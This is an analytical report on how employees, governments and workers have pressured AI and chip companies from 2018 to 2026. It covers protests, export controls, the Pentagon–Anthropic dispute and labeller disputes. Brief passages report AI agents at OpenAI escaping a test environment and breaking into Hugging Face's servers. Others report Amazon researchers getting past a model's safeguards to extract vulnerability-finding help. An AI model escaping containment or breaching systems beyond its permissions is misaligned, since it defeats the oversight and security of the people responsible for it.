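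On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Six days later Pichai published AI principles. They ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other work for armed forces.

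This was a level 4 concession, and the protest almost certainly caused it. Greene had been trying to win more government business, so she had not planned to end the military work, and she reportedly told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018). The concession also cost Google little. According to leaked emails, Google's share was about $15 million over 18 months, less than 0.01% of its parent company's revenue, though the budget might later have grown to $250 million a year.

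Google's employees kept the company out of the Pentagon's Project Maven but did not stop the project. Other companies fully replaced Google, so the Pentagon did not have to give up anything. The Intercept (2019) noted that other large technology companies had wanted the project from the start. Palantir, a data analysis company, became its main supplier and in 2024 won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million.

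The pledge restrained Google for a while. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security clearances. By December 2022 it had accepted a share of the replacement contract. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance, after six years and eight months. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) pointed out that the promise had come from the Maven protest. Google executives defended the change by saying democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

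### About 50 dismissals over Project Nimbus

Google handled its next large protest over military work differently, by firing employees. Since 2021 it and Amazon had shared a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024 employees who wanted Google to drop the contract held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and had fired about 50 within a week. The organisers said some of those fired had only been standing nearby, but Google said it had confirmed that all of them took part in disruption.

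The protesters won no concessions. Nimbus was worth far more than Maven, and Israeli officials had said in 2021 that its terms barred the companies from withdrawing because of a boycott. Google had also cut 12,000 jobs the year before. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest, which made it harder to organise another.

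### OpenAI's staff revolt and its exit agreements

OpenAI's employees had won much more five months before the Nimbus sit-ins. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Dozens of employees announced on Sunday night that they were quitting (Efrati, *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won’t Return*). By Monday, most of the roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had promised them all jobs. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match any OpenAI employee's cash and shares (Fortune, 2023). The signers could therefore leave together and lose little, while the board had no way to replace them.

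Altman returned within five days. Three of the directors who had removed him left the board, and their replacements were seen as friendlier to investors. But the staff did not dictate every term. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman lost their board seats, and Altman accepted an independent investigation, according to Semafor. He regained his board seat in March 2024 and was still chief executive in late 2026.

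The result does not fit easily on the concession scale, because it changed who ran OpenAI rather than what the company built or sold. Investors also wanted Altman back, and employees had a financial interest in his return, because his removal had endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The result therefore does not prove that the same people could have made OpenAI slow down.

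Former employees won a smaller victory against OpenAI in May 2024. The company had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth. On 17 May the news site Vox reported the terms. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, though Vox later published company documents that contained the terms and bore his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

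This was a level 2 concession. OpenAI gave up little, since it said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and keeping the terms would have made recruitment harder. The change seems to have lasted. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in 2026, told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier developer with terms as strict as DeepMind's lifelong ban on disparagement. But OpenAI's concession did not settle the wider complaint. In June 2024 a group made up mostly of former OpenAI employees accused AI companies of retaliating against people who spoke out about safety, The Verge reported in *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

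### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's Israeli military contracts since 2024, and Microsoft had fired several of them. In May 2025 the company announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August, The Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft opened a second review nine days later.

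Protests at Microsoft's headquarters intensified that month. Employees and supporters set up a camp, and some occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired more employees. On 25 September, however, Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because the company did not allow customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

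The timing suggests that the press reports mattered more than the protests, at least directly. More than a year of protest had led to a review that cleared the company, whereas the articles led to a concession within seven weeks. Smith also credited The Guardian's reporting. Microsoft said it did not look at customers' data, so it needed outsiders to learn what the data contained. The protests may still have made the story harder to ignore, and the journalists relied partly on sources and documents from inside Microsoft, so it is hard to separate employee pressure from press pressure.

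Like Maven, this was a level 4 concession in which the customer had a good substitute. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

### Military contracts in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to hold to similar limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Both companies later signed contracts that let the military use their models for any lawful purpose, but they responded to the protests differently.

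At OpenAI, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI had published only part of the text, so other clauses might weaken the guarantee. At best this was a partial level 4 concession, and customers may have done as much as employees to win it.

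Google's contract, reported in April, contained no such guarantee. Under its terms, Google's models were "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording put no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Bullock read the contract as even requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that interfered with lawful government uses. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. Google made no concession and told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

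A thousand people were only about 0.5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, a tenth of the share that had signed the Maven letter. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some employees had never heard of the new letter. Google's competitors had also accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would only put it at a disadvantage. In 2018 it had been the only company facing the Maven protest.

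### The DeepMind union drive

Some DeepMind employees in London decided they needed something more durable than letters. They want a union agreement that would let them refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology for automated killing or surveillance. In October 2026 Liguori, who had supported the union, publicly resigned over the military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Others left for similar reasons, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

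On 12 November two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The ballot would cover about 1,000 Google DeepMind employees according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), or 1,200 according to Steinhorn. The unions said that management had treated months of talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith. The vote had not taken place by the beginning of December.

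Even if the unions win, Google may not have to discuss military work. Its lawyers argue that the employees could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and the committee can normally impose bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. If the lawyers are right, the employees would have to win the right to refuse projects by persuasion or by threatening to strike.

Google has made some smaller concessions. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind began considering changes to its lifelong ban on disparagement after Liguori published her contract, but the article is sympathetic to the union and relies on its supporters. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a third union, Prospect, won permission to speak to Google's British staff. Both steps belong at level 2, and the first was still unfinished.

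### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest joint letter of 2026, concerned level 5, the speed at which companies build stronger models. It was published on 28 July with 1,171 signatures, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond human control. It asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down.

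The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Anthropic, which had the highest share, was also the company whose management agreed most openly. Axios reported that Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, so the letter can hardly have persuaded the company.

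Supporters saw the modest request as a strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the wording played down the danger. Experts told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, which is a good reason to ask a government first.

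The letter made it easier for executives to discuss a slowdown in public, and Amodei went on to call for one. Changes in what companies built are much harder to find. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. OpenAI deactivated an unreleased research model that summer, but because of the Hugging Face break-in. The letter won no concession from developers at level 5, though it had not asked for one.

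### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it could no longer trust them. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

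The three gave different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They urged OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor and to honour its commitment to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

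Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence that OpenAI says it has. The three may have both broken rules and annoyed managers by pressing for safety. Their letter had won no visible concession when OpenAI replied, though the company told NPR that it had not abandoned its commitment to safety (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The dismissals may discourage other employees from working closely with outside evaluators, whatever the reason for them. OpenAI could do without three people far more easily than without 700.

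### Does staff pressure work only when it suits the company?

A common view is that employees win when their demand fits the company's commercial interest or its stated mission. The table applies this view to the main demands. The entries in the two middle columns are judgements, and readers may reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Demand | Commercial interest | Stated mission or policy | Result |
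|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Maven, 2018 | Slightly against | Mostly for | Level 4; pledge removed in 2025 |
| Bring back Altman, 2023 | Strongly for | Disputed | Won; still in force |
| Leave Nimbus, 2024 | Against | Disputed | Nothing |
| End OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Roughly neutral | For | Level 2; apparently still in force |
| Cut off Israeli military, 2025 | Against | For, on surveillance | Level 4, for some services to one unit |
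| Limit OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Mixed | For | Partly level 4 |
| Limit Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Against | No longer clearly for | Nothing |

The results fit the companies' commercial interests fairly well. The largest victory was the most profitable one for investors, and in the two outright failures, meeting the employees' demands would have cost Google valuable government business. Most of the other concessions cost the companies little. Luders's idea of concession cost explains this pattern without a separate theory of employees.

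A company's stated mission is a less reliable guide, partly because the company can rewrite it. Google's pledge would have given its employees a strong argument in 2026 if Google had not deleted it 14 months earlier. A published policy seems to help most when the company would lose little by giving way and someone can show that it is breaking its own rule, as the journalists did with Microsoft.

Almost any concession can be explained afterwards as good business, so the explanation risks being circular. Maven is the case least open to this problem, because Google's cloud managers clearly wanted the contract before the protest. The employees changed the company's interest by making the contract more trouble than it was worth. They did not need to agree with management beforehand, but the contract had to be small enough for the trouble to outweigh its value.

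By this reasoning, employees would have to cause far more disruption than a petition can to get a profitable model delayed. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their systems need constant maintenance. She may be right, but no researchers at a frontier developer have gone on strike yet, and AI may be able to do more of that maintenance the longer they wait.

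## Governments' control of chips, exports and contracts, 2022–2026

Unlike employees, who can withhold only their own work, a government can forbid others to supply a developer and punish those who disobey. The United States used this power against Chinese AI developers from 2022, and twice in 2026 against an American developer, Anthropic.

### Why chips look like the strongest pressure point

Nearly every frontier developer depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. TSMC and ASML are foreign, but the US government can restrict what all three companies sell. Chip factories around the world use American design software and American tools, and ASML builds light sources for its machines in San Diego. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US can require a licence for foreign-made goods if the factory relies on certain American technology. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let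 ASML ship an EUV machine to China since 2019.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut an opponent off. Farrell and Newman call the second power the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. The US searched its data for terrorist finance after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Farrell and Newman also expected targeted states to look for ways around the hubs.

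Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is:

- **detectable**, since training a frontier model takes a large building full of chips that draws a lot of power;
- **excludable**, since a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to hand over, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm;
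- **quantifiable**, since officials can count chips and compare their speeds.

The concentrated supply chain makes all three easier to use. But the paper warned that controls become less effective as developers learn to do more with less compute, and that the controls could intrude on privacy or concentrate power in whoever runs them.

### Six changes of the rules on China

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the US had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department issued its first broad export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China.

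| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Extends the rule to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Chinese chipmakers draw on stockpiles |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Nvidia takes a $4.5 billion charge |
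| July–August 2025 | Allows the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Chinese officials discourage companies from buying it |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows the much faster H200 in return for 25% | Chinese officials at first hold up imports |

The first rule caught a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on calculating speed and one on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and left the calculating speed of its best chip alone. The 2023 rule dropped the test for links and relied mainly on a score:

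score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, far above the limit of 4,800. The H20 performs 148 trillion and scores about 2,370, just under a second limit of 2,400 that applied to chips with less processing power per square millimetre. Its lower processing power made the H20 slow at training models, but Nvidia gave it more memory than the H100, which made it good at running them.

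Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that selling chips to China would keep developers there dependent on American technology, and the Trump administration came to agree for some chips. It also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials had issued in their last week to limit chip exports to most of the world. The Commerce Department thought the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

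China could also apply pressure, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of them, and some car factories outside China soon had to stop production. The US responded in May by restricting sales of chip design software to China, then lifted those restrictions in July as part of a deal on rare earths. That autumn, the US extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, and China announced far wider controls on rare earths. Within weeks, both governments suspended their new rules for a year. These disputes were as much about trade as about AI, but they show that a government that restricts another country's supplies can also be vulnerable to restrictions on its own.

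### Did the controls hold Chinese developers back?

The controls were an attempt to impose level 5 on Chinese companies from outside, by making stronger models harder to build, rather than to win a concession from them. They clearly reduced China's access to compute. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the US had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China about 15%, though the dataset covered only a minority of the world's machines. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

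The gap between models was much smaller. The research group Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the start of 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months.

A rough calculation suggests how a large gap in compute can turn into a fairly short delay. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A developer with a fifth of its rival's compute needs log₂(5), or about 2.3, halvings to match what the rival has already built. That takes 2.3 × 8, or roughly 19 months. The actual lag was less than half as long, so Chinese developers probably had other ways of making up the difference. (National totals are a crude guide to what any one company can use, and the eight-month figure is itself uncertain.)

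Chinese developers obtained some of their chips legally. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export rule. DeepSeek's methods were also unusually efficient, and the chip shortage gave it a strong reason to develop them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range rather weakens the claim that chips are easy to count, at least once they have left the seller.

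Chip controls also do not prevent distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three and supports tighter chip controls, so it had an interest in making the accusation. It is hard to say how much distillation contributed to the quality of the Chinese developers' models.

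China's own chips contributed less than their publicity suggested. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Many of Huawei's chips also contained parts that TSMC had made for an intermediary before TSMC discovered they were going to Huawei. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2025 output would have about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster.

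Supporters of the controls can therefore point to a persistent shortage of compute and to Chinese factories that still had no working EUV machine. The lag might also have been shorter, or disappeared, if Chinese companies had been able to buy what they wanted.

Critics reply that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. China had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, so it already wanted independence, but before 2022 Chinese developers had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. When the US government allowed sales again, the Chinese government hesitated, which is probably the best evidence that the controls had changed Chinese policy in a way the US could not simply undo.

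Both accounts can be right, since they concern different periods. China was slow to replace imports with its own products, so the controls constrained it for several years, but they also gave it more reason to complete the replacement. The controls did not stop Chinese companies from building stronger models. Losing sales in China did not do Nvidia much visible harm, because customers elsewhere bought everything it could make. Its annual revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $216 billion three years later.

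### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it, and on mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that existing law did not account for what AI could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

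This was a level 4 demand, but the customer wanted fewer limits on use, whereas Google's and Microsoft's employees wanted more.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force a company to supply goods that the government considers essential to national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

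The California judge, Rita Lin, called Hegseth's instruction a secondary boycott. It worked like the campaign against Huntingdon's banks, since a large contractor would lose far more by defying the Pentagon than by dropping Anthropic. Taken literally, the instruction would also have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services to the military and to Anthropic's customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a government project. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stayed in force.

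They were in force only briefly before Lin suspended them on 26 March, so their full cost never became clear. In May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. The law before Lin defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The government based its whole case on a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. In it, officials warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during military operations, but the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic could not reach a model once the military had installed it. One day after the formal designation,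 a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It relied on a 2018 procurement law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon would eventually need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Judge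 Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has overturned pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on federal use and the boycott by contractors.

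Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the Pentagon's pressure. The Pentagon still got much of what it wanted from OpenAI, which announced a military deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and later from Google. Both companies may have wanted the business anyway, but they had also just seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic for refusing.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was for selected organisations that defend computer systems, and Fable 5 was a version of the same model with stronger safeguards for the public. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to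 suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, The Wall Street Journal traced the order to concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised with the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic and is one of its main cloud suppliers. Amazon apparently achieved more by talking to the government than most campaigners do by pressing a developer directly.

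Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had often sent such letters to companies that sold chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but Lawfare noted that this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the legal basis novel, because the department had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review. An Anthropic customer with staff in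 Canada sued to overturn the order.

Anthropic obeyed but said the government was wrong. It reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities in its tests. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers, who could use one of those models instead. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but it named the models it had tested, which makes its claim easier to check.

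On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless programming requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help test them, and a share of its compute for research.

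The filter was a level 3 concession, and the order plainly caused it, because Anthropic built it with the government within weeks to block the technique in the report. The promises are harder to attribute to the order, since Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years and an executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary cooperation. None of this reached level 5, as Anthropic did not agree to train fewer or weaker models.

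The order also affected Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so customers could not fully escape the restrictions by changing supplier. The Center for American Progress called the result "de facto licensing", because a company that has seen a rival lose its best product overnight may not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

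### Why Anthropic refused one demand and met the other

The most obvious difference is legal. In February the Pentagon could threaten to take its business elsewhere and punish Anthropic for refusing, but it did not order the company to change its terms. In June Anthropic faced an order that took effect immediately, and wilful violations of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. Before the order, Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, citing Politico). Anthropic refused those requests but soon afterwards obeyed an order on the same subject, which is strong evidence that the legal force mattered.

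Anthropic also had more to lose by conceding to the Pentagon than by conceding in June. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would have meant giving up two limits permanently, which Anthropic told the court would "erode the very purpose" it was founded for. It would also have shown every other government customer that the limits were negotiable. In June the government wanted a better safeguard against hackers, which Anthropic could supply without embarrassment because it advertises its caution. Anthropic had already said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, though through a more transparent process than this one.

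The June order was more disruptive than the February measures. The February measures threatened Anthropic's government work and frightened other customers, but most could keep using Claude while the courts decided. The June order removed Anthropic's best models from the whole market at once. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove suggests that open conflict with the government could have interfered with the sale.

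Developers also have little reason to concede if they expect punishment either way. In June, repairing a safeguard led fairly directly to the end of the order. In the Pentagon case, however, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude even if it signed. Lin took this to mean that accepting the terms would not have protected the company, but the appeals court disagreed.

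### Has anyone else moved a chip supplier?

There are few examples of anyone outside government changing what a major chip supplier does, and the clearest ones concern land and jobs. In October 2023, TSMC abandoned a plan to build a factory in Longtan, in northern Taiwan, after residents protested against losing their land. It built elsewhere in Taiwan, so this was a level 2 concession followed by displacement. That December, construction unions in Arizona won an agreement with TSMC on training, safety and local hiring, after months of objecting to its plan to bring in workers from Taiwan. Neither campaign tried to influence who got the chips or how they were used.

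Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are hard to boycott effectively. TSMC and ASML sell only to other businesses, and video gamers, the Nvidia customers most like ordinary shoppers, bring in less than a tenth of its revenue. While demand for accelerators exceeds supply, another customer will buy any that a boycotter refuses. Employees could do more damage, particularly at ASML, where few outsiders have the skills to replace them, but there is little sign that they have tried to use this leverage to influence AI developers.

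People who want tighter control over chips have mostly lobbied governments. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to be able to confirm their location, to make smuggling easier to spot. By December Nvidia had built software that did this, but made installing it optional for customers.

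## Data labellers, writers and actors, 2023–2026

AI developers also depend on contract workers, who label the text, images and video that models learn from and rate the models' answers. They depend too on writers and actors, who make the films, series and games that developers want their models to imitate. From 2023, labellers and Hollywood unions both fought over AI. Labellers have won very little, while writers and actors have won detailed rules from the studios that hire them, but not from AI developers.

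### Kenyan workers at Sama

Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco with a large office in Nairobi, worked for both OpenAI and Meta. From late 2021 some of its staff read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. In January 2023 the magazine TIME reported that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for this work and that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. According to *Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023), OpenAI replied in part that it had left pay and mental health care to its contractor. Nike once gave a similar answer about its suppliers' factories.

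By then the workers could no longer withhold their labour, because Sama had ended the OpenAI contracts in early 2022. The contracts were worth about $200,000, or 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Paying the workers another $2 an hour would have cost OpenAI about $32,000. In Luders's terms, the concession cost was tiny, apart from the precedent, but the disruption cost was close to zero.

Sama also did most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). Moderators watched violent and abusive posts for eight hours a day and earned about $414 a month (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*), or roughly $2.40 an hour for a 40-hour week. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating, and Meta gave the work to another contractor, Majorel. On 1 May more than 150 people who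 had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to found the African Content Moderators Union, though many had already lost those jobs and could no longer strike.

### The cases against Meta

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 over working conditions and the right to form a union. In March 2023 a group that grew to about 185 moderators brought a second case. They said Sama had dismissed them for organising and Majorel had then refused to consider them for jobs (Legalbrief's *Lawsuit against Meta to proceed in Kenya*). They sought $1.6 billion in compensation (TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*).

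Meta argued that a Kenyan court could not try a company that was not registered in Kenya. The labour court rejected this argument in both cases in early 2023. In an interim ruling that June, it also treated Meta as the moderators' main employer and Sama as its agent. Settlement talks began in August and collapsed in October. DW's *Kenya* (2023) reported that the moderators had rejected Meta's offer as too low. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases could go ahead.

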